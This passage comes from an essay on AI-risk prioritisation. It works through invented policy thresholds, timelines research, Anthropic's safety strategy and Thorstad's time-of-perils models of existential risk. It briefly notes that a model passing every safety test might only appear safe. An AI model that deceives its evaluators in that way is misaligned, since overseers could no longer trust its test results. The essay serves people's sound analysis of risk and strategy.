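One reason is that the risk may multiply the value of every option by the same factor, as *T* did for the foundation's two projects in the previous section. If one research project would remove 2% of the risk, and another at the same price would remove 1%, the first is twice as good whether the risk is 1% or 90%. This supports harsimony's claim about the list of projects, at least for a funder with a fixed sum that it must spend on reducing AI risk. A funder that can also keep its money, or spend it on malaria, will require each project to do a certain amount of good per dollar. The weaker project might meet that requirement at a 90% risk but not at 1%. As the risk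 rises, more projects qualify for funding, but their ranking stays the same.

The risk estimate can even change how projects rank against each other if some of them do good in ways other than lowering the risk. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor distinguish two ways of improving the long-term future. The first is to make an AI takeover less likely. The second is to improve the future people get if AI does not take over, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. The second helps only if there is no takeover, so they multiply its value by the chance of avoiding one.

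Suppose a future without a takeover is worth 100 units on average and a future after a takeover is worth nothing. Project A removes 2% of the takeover risk, and project B makes a future without a takeover 1% better.

| Risk of AI takeover | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 33% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 1.80 | 0.10 |

At a 1% risk, B is about fifty times as good as A, while at 90%, A is eighteen times as good as B. This answers harsimony's challenge. Someone could sensibly fund coup prevention at 1% and drop it at 90%, because at 90% there will probably be no human government left to protect. The example assumes that A removes the same fraction of a small risk as of a large one. That may well be false, but B would still lose nine-tenths of its value as the risk rose from 1% to 90%.

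An estimate can also change a lot without crossing a threshold that would change the decision. The company in the first section, which could halve the risk by delaying six months to test its system, should delay at any risk above 0.2%. It should therefore delay at both 1% and 90%, although the delay is ninety times as useful at 90%.

Finally, the risk estimate matters little to people who have few options. If a charity's founding documents allow it to fund only alignment research, and it has one good applicant, almost no estimate will change what it does. Another commenter on *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* compared humanity to a driver heading for a cliff with failed brakes. The driver needs to know whether there is one minute left or ten days, because that determines what is worth trying, but the chance of dying in the fall matters only as a reason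 to act. The analogy suits a researcher whose only options are ways of preventing a catastrophe, but it fits poorly for a company or government that is still advancing AI and can choose how fast to do so.

### Three policies

The next example uses invented numbers to show where precision matters. A government counts an AI catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 units. It can do nothing, adopt a moderate policy that costs 5 units and cuts the risk by 30%, or adopt a strict policy that costs 80 units and cuts the risk by 70%. If the baseline risk is *p*, the expected losses are:

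- doing nothing: 1,000 × *p*
- moderate policy: 5 + 700 × *p*
- strict policy: 80 + 300 × *p*

The moderate policy is better than doing nothing when 300 × *p* is more than 5, which means a risk above about 1.7%. The strict policy is better than the moderate one when 400 × *p* is more than 75, which means a risk above 18.75%.

| Baseline risk | Doing nothing | Moderate policy | Strict policy | Best choice |
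|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 12 | 83 | Nothing |
| 2% | 20 | 19 | 86 | Moderate |
| 10% | 100 | 75 | 110 | Moderate |
| 18% | 180 | 131 | 134 | Moderate |
| 20% | 200 | 145 | 140 | Strict |
| 90% | 900 | 635 | 350 | Strict |

This government's policy is the same at a 2% risk as at 18%, changes at 20%, and then stays the same up to 90%. If the estimate is "about 10%", being right to within an order of magnitude isn't good enough, because the risk could be 3% or 30%, which call for different policies. If the estimate is "about 90%", it can be much less precise.

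If we ignore differences in what people mean by a catastrophe, we can use the published estimates as values of *p*. The sceptics' 0.12% favours doing nothing. Carlsmith's original 5% favours the moderate policy, and so does his later figure of more than 10%, unless he meant much more. Hinton's range of 10% to 20% crosses the upper threshold, so he would have to narrow it before the government could use it to choose between the moderate and strict policies. Musk's and Yampolskiy's estimates both favour the strict policy, even though Musk thinks humanity will probably survive and Yampolskiy thinks it almost certainly won't.

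Near a threshold, a small change in the risk estimate can change which policy is best, but choosing the wrong one does little harm. A government that keeps the moderate policy at a 20% risk does only 5 units worse than it would under the best policy, compared with 285 units worse at a 90% risk.

The thresholds also depend on which policies are available. If parliament will never pass the moderate policy, the government must choose between doing nothing and the strict policy, and the threshold between those two is 11.4%. It would do nothing at 10% and adopt the strict policy at 15%, although the moderate policy would have been best at both. Because each option's expected loss is a straight line in *p*, two options can have at most one threshold between them, and three can have at most two. More options can mean more thresholds, so a government choosing among twenty policies may need a much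 more precise estimate of *p* than a charity choosing between two.

Other premises change the thresholds but not the risk estimate. If the moderate policy cuts the risk by 50% instead of 30%, the strict policy becomes worthwhile only when the risk is above 37.5%. A government that put the risk at 25% would then switch from the strict policy to the moderate one, even though its risk estimate had not changed.

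The size of the loss also matters, which helps to explain the dispute between harsimony and Shulman. If a catastrophe means a loss of 20,000 units instead of 1,000, and the policies cost the same as before, the upper threshold falls from 18.75% to about 0.9%. The strict policy is then best at every risk from 1% to 99%, as harsimony thought.

But this result assumes that the strict policy sacrifices only something like money or delayed products, a loss that stays at 80 units however bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose instead that the policy creates an 8% chance that a rival gets AGI first and does equally great harm with it. In the original example, that chance is also a loss of 80 units. But when a catastrophe becomes twenty times as bad, so does this loss, and the upper threshold ends up at about 20%, almost where it started. Shulman's example of racing has this form. A 1% risk is therefore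 enough to justify caution when the loss from caution is small next to the catastrophe, but if caution could lead to another catastrophe, the government has to know which chance is larger, however high the stakes are.

### When the date matters

The foundation could choose between its two projects without considering how likely powerful AI is to arrive this century, but the date of arrival can change a choice like that. Some projects produce results within months and others take a decade, and results that come too late may be useless.

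Campos (2022), in *AGI timelines in governance*, argued that the right actions depend on when AGI arrives, replying to Miles Brundage's suggestion that they are mostly the same whatever the date. If AGI comes before 2030, a company already trying to build it will probably succeed first, and governments will probably be too slow to pass laws that help much, so it makes sense to work with the companies. If AGI comes later, governments and many more companies will probably be in the race, China is more likely to lead it, and students who take an interest now will have had time to become useful.

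MacAskill and Taylor reach similar conclusions for three dates at which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

| | Better if advanced AI comes early | Better if it comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Campos | Encouraging companies to take security seriously; improving how companies govern themselves; outreach to senior researchers | Building the safety community in general; building one in China; working with national governments |
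| MacAskill and Taylor | Detailed plans that rely on techniques already available; investing in the leading AI companies | Outreach to school and college students; supporting candidates for junior political office; building a safety community in China |

Campos gave each entry a confidence level, such as 85% for encouraging companies to take security seriously and 65% for working with national governments. These are probabilities that the strategy matters more on that side of 2030 than on the other, not that it is the best strategy on either side. Some of the reasoning is also out of date. Campos named OpenAI and DeepMind as the most likely builders, followed by the large technology companies and then a list of young laboratories, but didn't mention Anthropic. By November 2026, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put Anthropic's value at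 about $1.3 trillion.

A commenter objected to the idea of having "a timeline". With uncertainty this large, moving one's median date by two years changes the chance of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points. The commenter preferred to ask which strategies would help if AGI arrives in 2030. Campos agreed that large funders should plan for the full range of dates, but thought this was too demanding for individuals and most organisations. Campos thought they should instead aim to solve their part of the problem by a particular year.

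In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord sides with the commenter. His median date for AI capable enough to take over the world if it were misaligned is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. He points out that even Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting advanced AI soon, has a median of 2030 and gives a 24% chance that it comes after the next two presidential terms.

Ord then applies such a range to writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have an effect. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. A five-year project therefore has to be at least 1.25 times as good as a quick one to be worth choosing, or twice as good for somebody who sees an even chance of arrival within five years. A project can still be that much better, because a person's best option is often several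 times better than the next one. Ord guesses that when somebody's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for an early arrival. Against this, he notes that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favours projects that help soon.

MacAskill and Taylor ask where a given effort would do the most good, leaving aside how likely each date is. For work against takeover, they multiply the reduction in risk by the value of the future the work would save. Each scored that value separately by multiplying the chances of avoiding other disasters, such as extreme concentration of power.

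| Date of full automation | Taylor's score | MacAskill's score |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor's and MacAskill's scores for 2027 differ almost fivefold, but both rank 2035 highest, and the difference in level mostly cancels out when they compare dates. On Taylor's scores, someone should focus on 2027 rather than 2035 if they could remove at least 29% more takeover risk in the 2027 case, and on MacAskill's, at least 54% more. They think experienced researchers who can start today plausibly meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a short time, so they should focus more on 2035. For work on improving a takeover-free future, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour later dates such as 2045, because they expect a better chance of avoiding takeover if AI takes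 longer to arrive.

They call many of these inputs guesses and admit that they might have ranked 2027 first on a different day. The method is easier to defend than the ranking, and a funder can use it to ask how much more risk its own work could remove if the date were early than if it were late.

The risk estimate can affect which arrival dates for advanced AI to plan for. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, argues that somebody with a low p(doom) probably thinks most of the danger lies in an unusually early arrival, before anyone is ready. Suppose an early arrival has a 20% chance and would bring a 30% risk, while a later one would bring a 5% risk. The total risk is 10%, and 6 of those 10 points come from the early case, so a person who wants to prevent a catastrophe should give that case special attention. Somebody with a very high p(doom) might instead focus on a late arrival. If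 an early one means almost certain disaster, humanity's remaining chances lie mostly in the late case, where extra effort could make a difference. Two people who agree that early arrival is more dangerous could therefore choose projects aimed at different arrival dates because one puts the overall risk at 10% and the other at 90%.

One reader of Delaney's essay suggested a simpler rule: do the work for early dates now and the work for late dates later, if we get the chance. This is sensible when the work can wait, but MacAskill and Taylor point out that some of it can't. Delaney gives the example of building a community of researchers, which nobody can rush at the end.

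### When the difficulty of alignment matters

Shulman supported his reply to harsimony with a passage by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wrote that if there were good arguments that alignment will be very hard, funders could put a lot of money and talent into spreading those arguments and pressing for cooperation between developers. If there were good arguments that alignment will not be very hard, they could instead help the countries, companies and people most likely to make wise decisions to move faster. These projects work against each other, so a funder that split its money evenly between them might achieve very little.

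Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes what the company would do in three scenarios. In the optimistic one, techniques available in 2023, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers and training it to follow written principles, are largely sufficient for alignment. The main dangers are then misuse, mass automation and shifts in power between countries, and Anthropic might move its efforts towards helping policymakers with them. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is possible but enough scientific and engineering work could prevent it, so Anthropic would look for safe training methods and spread them. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more intelligent than people. Anthropic would then collect evidence of this and raise the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building such systems.

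Anthropic expected technical safety research to have the most effect in the intermediate scenario, because it would be less necessary in the optimistic one and unlikely to work in the pessimistic one. On this view, the value of the research doesn't simply rise with the danger. The choice of technique also depends on how hard the safety problem is. The company thought it could make good progress by improving existing training methods if the problem is fairly easy, but if it is fairly hard, the most promising approach might be interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is doing from its internal workings.

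A funder can't decide which scenario to prepare for from a risk estimate alone. Suppose two funders both put the risk at 50%, but for reasons that should lead them to fund almost entirely different work. The first thinks alignment is a hard engineering problem that the field has an even chance of solving in time, and so expects more engineering to improve the odds. The second thinks alignment is equally likely to be trivial or impossible, and so expects more engineering to make no difference. The second funder should spend the money on finding out which case is true and on preparing a way to halt development.

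In 2023, Anthropic did not claim to know which scenario was true. It described its research as a portfolio of safer training methods and ways to tell how safe a system is, and it called learning more about which scenario was true one of its top priorities. This could be very difficult because, the company warned, the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes every safety test might be safe, or it might only appear safe. Anthropic hoped that interpretability would eventually tell these apart, and said that until there was enough evidence to rule out a pessimistic scenario, people should act as though they might be in one.

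By late 2026 Anthropic was stating its strategy differently, although its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that its basic theory was still that a careful developer can make its own systems safer and push its competitors to do the same. He argued that the chance of disaster depends on what developers and governments do, and isn't fixed like the odds in a roll of the dice. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed AI could be built safely, and added in brackets that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In 2023 a halt was one of three planned responses, but in this sentence Amodei presents it as an exception and doesn't specify what evidence would trigger it.

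Amodei argued for going more slowly and proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself or the most advanced models can progress. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. It was also moving technical staff to safety and security work and, Scripps News reported, would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones.

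Its public commitments have changed as well. In 2023 the company planned to promise that it would develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a critic's complaint that the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about the risk. Anthropic now also publishes a roadmap of goals with deadlines. One goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that works at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. It set a deadline of January 2027 and reported that it had finished in October 2026. That work would be useful even in the optimistic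 scenario, since an aligned model can still help someone build a weapon.

The six-week delay is worthwhile if six more weeks of work can make the next model noticeably safer. That is possible only in the intermediate scenario, where the problem is neither already solved nor far beyond current methods. Mowshowitz argues more broadly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic can justify its strategy only if good execution and moderate caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and he thinks the company's best practices are still far from adequate. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, also considers the strategy deeply flawed, but concedes that it might be the best one available if the risk of misalignment is negligible.

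## Does a higher risk make reducing it more valuable?

Whether Anthropic's strategy makes sense depends on how far its precautions can lower the risk, and we can't learn that from an estimate of the risk. In April 2026, the philosopher Elliott Thornley made a similar point about individuals deciding whether to work on AI safety. He thought both sides were wrong in the debate over whether this work is a Pascal's mugging, a term from a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your money and promises an enormous benefit that he almost certainly can't deliver. Critics sometimes say that it is, and defenders often reply that it can't be because p(doom) is high.

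In one thought experiment, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. When you object that this sounds like a mugging, he replies that it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50%. He is right about the chance, but giving him your wallet still isn't worthwhile, because it would almost certainly not affect the coin. The decision depends not on the 50%, which is the baseline risk, but on the marginal risk reduction, the amount by which a given action lowers the probability of catastrophe.

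Thornley nevertheless believed that one person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to act on. He wrote that the outcome is still open and that almost anyone can reach a president or the head of an AI company through about four introductions. A reader added that policymakers are fairly easy to meet and often already distrust large technology companies. This is weak evidence, though, because people who want to speed up AI development can use the same introductions, and meeting a politician is far from enough to change the risk.

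Another reader gave a better reason to reject the charge of mugging, which is that small contributions add up. Suppose 10,000 people could together lower the risk of extinction from 20% to 19%. On average, each of them would lower it by one in a million, which would save 8,000 lives in expectation, given a world population of about eight billion. If they all dismissed their contributions as too small to bother with, the risk would stay at 20%. Pilots reasonably practise for engine failures, although the chance that a single session prevents a crash is probably even smaller than one in a million.

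An action can also raise the risk. One reader argued that most people in AI safety think some respected projects in the field make a catastrophe more likely, though they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that people should count this possibility too. If somebody has a three-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe and a two-in-a-million chance of causing one, the net reduction in risk is one in a million, and a small error in either estimate could mean that they are actually increasing the risk.

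A commenter on LessWrong defended people who cite a high p(doom), writing that they are usually discussing what governments or society should do and take for granted that large-scale action could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley accepted this assumption for the world as a whole or the US government, but thought it too doubtful to leave unstated when applied to an individual.

### Three ways effort might lower the risk

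The amount of risk a project removes may depend on how high the risk was to begin with. (The economist Charles Jones's model of how much to spend on mitigation has a separate parameter for its effectiveness.) The table compares three simple assumptions about this relationship, each set so that the project removes exactly 1 percentage point when the risk is 50%.

| Risk before the project | Points removed if the project removes a fixed number of points | If it removes a fixed fraction of the risk | If it removes a fixed amount of log-odds |
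|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.04 |

A project might reduce the risk by a fixed number of percentage points if it blocks one route to catastrophe and the other routes are unlikely. But the reduction can't be the same at every level of risk, since at a 1% risk the project in the table would eliminate the risk entirely.

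In the earlier example, each of the foundation's two projects removed a fixed fraction of the part of the risk it addressed. A safety test that catches one dangerous system in fifty would work roughly this way, provided that the company acts on the result. Such a project removes 99 times as many percentage points when the risk is 99% as when it is 1%. People seem to have this in mind when they argue that a high p(doom) makes safety work more valuable.

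Log-odds need a little more explanation. The odds of a catastrophe are its probability *p* divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Removing a fixed amount of log-odds means multiplying the odds by a fixed factor. Going from 50% to 49% lowers the odds from 1 to about 0.96, so the project in the table multiplies the odds by 0.96 wherever it starts. If *d* is the amount of log-odds that a small project removes, the risk falls by approximately

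*d* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

The product *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.0099 when *p* is 1% or 99%, and 0.25 when *p* is 50%. The project therefore achieves the same at 1% as at 99%, and about 25 times as much at 50%.

To see why effort might work this way, suppose that alignment requires some unknown amount of work, and that a catastrophe happens if people do less than that before powerful AI arrives. An extra month of work prevents a catastrophe only if the work already planned would fall short by less than a month. If the risk is 1%, the planned work is almost certainly enough, and if it is 99%, the planned work almost certainly falls so far short that another month won't help. The extra month is most likely to be decisive between these extremes, which fits Anthropic's expectation that technical research would have the most effect in its intermediate scenario. If beliefs about the required amount follow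 a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution, each extra month lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by the same amount.

Work isn't always most useful when the risk is 50%. The funder in the previous section who thought alignment was equally likely to be trivial or impossible also put the risk at 50%, but an extra month of work would achieve nothing in either case. The log-odds assumption holds only if the difficulty has a single most likely range, with extreme values less likely on both sides.

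These assumptions also affect harsimony's comparison between cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90%. The two 9-point cuts are equally valuable if survival is worth the same in both cases, but they may not be equally difficult. If each project removes 2% of the remaining risk, the first cut takes 114 projects and the second takes five. With the log-odds projects in the table, each cut takes 60, because both cuts divide the odds of catastrophe by 11. The same 60 projects would lower a 50% risk to 8.3%, a reduction of almost 42 points.

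Without estimates of what different projects achieve, people have to choose between these assumptions by argument. The choice matters most when the risk is very high. Raising an estimate from 50% to 99% nearly doubles the value of a project that removes a fixed fraction of the risk, but cuts the value of one that lowers the log-odds by a small fixed amount by about 96%.

### What is it worth to get through this century?

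So far, each percentage point of risk removed has had the same value. But avoiding a catastrophe is worth less if another one is likely to follow. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad used this to challenge the idea that a high existential risk makes reducing it more important. He starts from a model by Ord in which every century of human existence has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of an existential catastrophe, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction.

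A century counts only if humanity gets through it. The chance of getting through the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of getting through the first two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and almost a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

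Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of getting through this century rises by *f* × *r*. If humanity does get through, it gains *v* for this century and then faces the same future as before, so getting through is worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*. The gain from the action is

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

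The initial risk cancels out, so cutting it by a given fraction is worth the same whether it is high or low. For example, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth removes 2 percentage points, and getting through the century is worth 5*v*, so the gain is 0.1*v*. Cutting a 2% risk by a tenth removes only 0.2 percentage points, but getting through the century is worth 50*v*, so the gain is again 0.1*v*.

If the action instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, a higher risk makes it less valuable. Thorstad notes that removing a given number of points is worth a hundred times as much at 0.2% as at 20%. Under the log-odds assumption, the gain is about *d* × (1 − *r*) × *v*, which also falls as the risk rises, though slowly at first. In this model, a higher risk doesn't make mitigation more valuable under any of the three assumptions.

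The gain cannot exceed *v*, even if the action eliminates this century's risk. Thorstad uses this limit to argue against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than, for example, reducing poverty. In the journal version of his paper, *High risk, low reward* (2023), he allows that some work on existential risk may still be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today. An action that cuts this century's risk by 1% has a gain of 0.01*v*, the value of one year of human existence.

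### What if the danger passes?

The letter *r* stands for two things in Thorstad's derivation, the risk in this century and the risk in every later one. The cancellation depends on both having the same value. In general,

gain = *f* × risk this century × value of getting through this century,

and only the middle term is a catastrophe estimate of the usual kind. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by 1% under three views of what comes afterwards.

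| | Risk this century is 2% | Risk this century is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Only this century counts | 0.0002*v* | 0.002*v* |
| Later centuries are as risky as this one | 0.01*v* | 0.01*v* |
| The risk later falls to 0.01% per century | 2*v* | 20*v* |

In the bottom row, getting through this century is worth 10,000*v*, because a risk of 0.01% per century leaves humanity with an expected 10,000 centuries, counting this one. If the risk is 20% now, the same action is 2,000 times as valuable as it would be if the risk stayed at 20%. Two people who agree about the risk this century could therefore still disagree by a factor of 2,000 about the value of reducing it.

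In the table, a higher risk estimate makes mitigation more valuable for somebody who counts only this century or who expects the danger to pass. It makes no difference for somebody who thinks a high risk now means an equally high risk forever.

This premise doesn't affect every decision. A funder choosing between two projects that both reduce this century's extinction risk can ignore later centuries, because they multiply the value of both projects by the same factor. The premise does matter when only one option reduces extinction risk. Suppose a donor could cut AI risk from 20% to 19.8%, or spend the same money on reducing poverty and add 0.1*v* to this century. (Both effects are unrealistically large for one donor, but only the comparison matters.) If later centuries are as dangerous as this one, the work on poverty is ten times as good. If the later risk is 0.01% per century, the AI work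 is 200 times as good. The two are equally good if the later risk is 2% per century.

The idea that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level is known as the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Thorstad points out that the fall has to be both large and early. He assumes a 20% risk in each dangerous century and calculates the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth:

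| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 70,000, so it hardly matters how safe the world would be afterwards. Thorstad compares humanity to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to try very hard to survive, because a long life may follow. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

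When Thorstad posted a version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one reader worked out when a higher risk raises the gain in this model. If there are *N* dangerous centuries and the later risk is low, the gain is nearly proportional to

*r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1),

which rises with *r* only until *r* reaches 1/*N*. For Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, the danger would have to last less than 600 years. With two dangerous centuries, the gain is greatest at a 50% risk and small at both 1% and 99%, just as it was under the log-odds assumption. The reason here is different. When the risk is very high in both centuries, getting through the first probably only means dying in the second.

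Another reader objected that Thorstad had cited estimates for this century, such as Ord's 1 in 6, as if they applied to every century. Ord gives humanity a 50% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, which would be impossible if the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century forever. Thorstad conceded that his terminology was misleading, and said his paper can be read as an argument that people who think the risk is very high now should probably believe in a time of perils. He disagrees with them mainly about whether they have good enough reasons to believe in it.

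### What if later centuries are worth more?

The model also assumes that every century has the same value, though future centuries could have many more people, living longer and better lives. Thorstad called this assumption "bonkers" in a reply on the forum, and his paper considers several ways value could grow. If value grows linearly, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one. If it grows with the square or cube of time, that century is worth 100 or 1,000 times as much. The next table gives the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk per century is constant.

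| How the value of a century changes | Constant risk of 20% | Constant risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Grows linearly | 0.5*v* | 50*v* |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5*v* | 49,950*v* |
| Grows with the cube of time | 60.5*v* | 75 million *v* |

Growth makes mitigation more valuable in both columns, but far more so when the risk is low, because humanity is then more likely to reach the later, more valuable centuries. A high constant risk is therefore a stronger reason to expect little from mitigation with growth than without it. Thorstad calculated that the gain at a 20% risk would reach about 24,000*v* only if value grew with the fifth power of time.

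One reader thought these were the wrong patterns of growth, because a civilisation spreading through space might grow extremely fast for a while and then run out of new places to go. The reader suspected that the value of a century could eventually be more than a billion times what it is today. Thorstad replied that he hadn't considered growth that levels off, and invited the reader to work out that case.

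A rough calculation shows that the timing of growth in value is decisive. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century, and the value of a century rises a billionfold and then stays there. If the rise happens next century, cutting this century's risk by 1% is worth about 8 million *v*, so mitigation can be astronomically valuable even if the risk stays at 20% in later centuries. If the rise happens 100 centuries from now, it adds only about 0.002*v*, because humanity has about a 1 in 5 billion chance of lasting that long. Someone who expects a high constant risk therefore needs to know how soon such growth could begin, which p(doom) doesn't measure.

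### Will the risk fall?

The most persuasive objection to assuming a constant risk works even if nobody is confident that the risk will fall. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk in each later century will be 20% and a 50% chance that it will be 0.01%. The average is about 10%, and a constant risk of 10% would give humanity an expected ten centuries. But the two possibilities give five centuries and 10,000 centuries, so the expectation is about 5,000. If humanity is still around after 20 centuries, it is almost certainly in the safer case, because only about 1% of the dangerous futures last that long. One forum reader compared this to a sports team that is expected to win 30% of its games in a season. If the team wins most of them, it was probably better than expected all along, rather than repeatedly lucky.

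With this even split, cutting a 20% risk this century by 1% is worth about 10*v*, half as much as if the fall in risk were certain. At a 1% chance of the safer future, the gain is still 0.21*v*, 21 times the result for a constant 20% risk. The safer future contributes less than the dangerous one only if its chance is below about 1 in 2,000. Shulman made the same argument and concluded that Thorstad would need to be more than 99% confident that humanity will never reach a safe and stable state. Shulman thought humanity had a better than even chance of reaching one.

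Thorstad agreed that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils hypothesis, in which the risk stays very low forever afterwards, can make mitigation astronomically valuable. He replied, among other things, that doubts accumulate. If somebody thinks reducing existential risk is 10¹⁵ times as good as the best alternative, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a time of perils still leaves it 10¹⁰ times as good. But doubts about the moral theory, or about whether the future will be good at all, might each remove another factor of ten or more. He also thought the risk might fall for a while and then rise again whenever somebody invents a new destructive technology, which would make the future much less valuable than a permanent fall would.

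His other reply was that the hypothesis is improbable to begin with, because it requires the risk to rise sharply, fall almost to nothing and then stay there for ever. He argued that few quantities in nature behave like this, so without a specific argument for the fall, people might reasonably give it a chance of less than one in a million.

A forum reader thought this was far too low. The reader argued that the risk must have been low for most of history, since humanity has survived for so long. Anyone who thinks it is high now has therefore already accepted a surprising jump, and a permanently high risk would be about as surprising as a return to a low one. Another reader replied that if big jumps are rare, the present high level will probably last, and that settling the question requires a close look at technology. The first reader partly conceded the point, but still put the odds against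 a time of perils at no more than about 1,000 to 1. Even at those odds, the 1% cut in the example would be worth 0.03*v*, three times as much as under a constant risk.

What could make the risk fall? Thorstad considers three answers in *High risk, low reward* and finds all of them too weak:

- **Humanity will become wiser.** Ord hopes that civilisation as a whole will grow more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. Uniting them all would give a government at most twenty times as many people to protect, and so at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk. He thinks the risk has to fall by much more than that.
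- **Humanity will become richer.** In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, people gain less from extra consumption as they grow richer, so they spend more on safety, and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, when most of the risk seems to come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which they don't do now.
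- **Humanity will settle other planets.** This would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but on Ord's estimates natural risks are already tiny. Thorstad doubts that an AI able to take over Earth would leave a few colonists on Mars alone.

Shulman gives a longer list of reasons to expect risk to decline. According to *Time of perils*, an entry in the forum's reference section, it includes aligned AI that blocks threats from misaligned AI, and AI police that could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He also expected cheap detection and sterilisation to protect people from engineered diseases. Thorstad questions the general claim that risk will decline, asking what would justify it if technology drives the risk and is advancing rapidly. Shulman's examples answer part of that question because they are technologies that protect people, but nobody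 knows whether such technologies will keep up with the dangerous ones.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, suggests that even a constant risk could be much lower than he assumes. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% a century, and another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought this at least ten times too high. By Thorstad's own result, a lower constant risk makes the same reduction more valuable. Removing 0.1 percentage points is worth about 0.01*v* when the risk is 10% a century and 0.1*v* when it is 1%.

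The argument that AI itself could end the danger raises too many separate questions for one paper, so Thorstad leaves it out. It is probably the most important argument for people worried about AI. One forum reader suggested that humanity faces the danger from AI only once, because if the first superhuman AI doesn't wipe people out, it will have a head start on any hostile AI that comes later. Another reader was less hopeful, because the AI would have to keep good values for millions of years and cooperate with AIs in distant colonies that might have different values.

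Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises people who calculate the value of preventing one catastrophe while ignoring other dangers. Preventing an AI takeover might gain humanity only a few centuries if aligned AI would not protect it from engineered pandemics, but could be worth thousands of times as much if it would. Carlsmith's six premises end with the catastrophe and don't cover what an aligned AI would do, so changing this assumption would not change his 5% estimate.

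## How much should be spent, and when does the answer become nothing?

The dispute about later centuries matters less if the interests of people alive today alone justify spending on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, sets future generations aside and asks how much income a selfish society should give up to lower the risk from AI.

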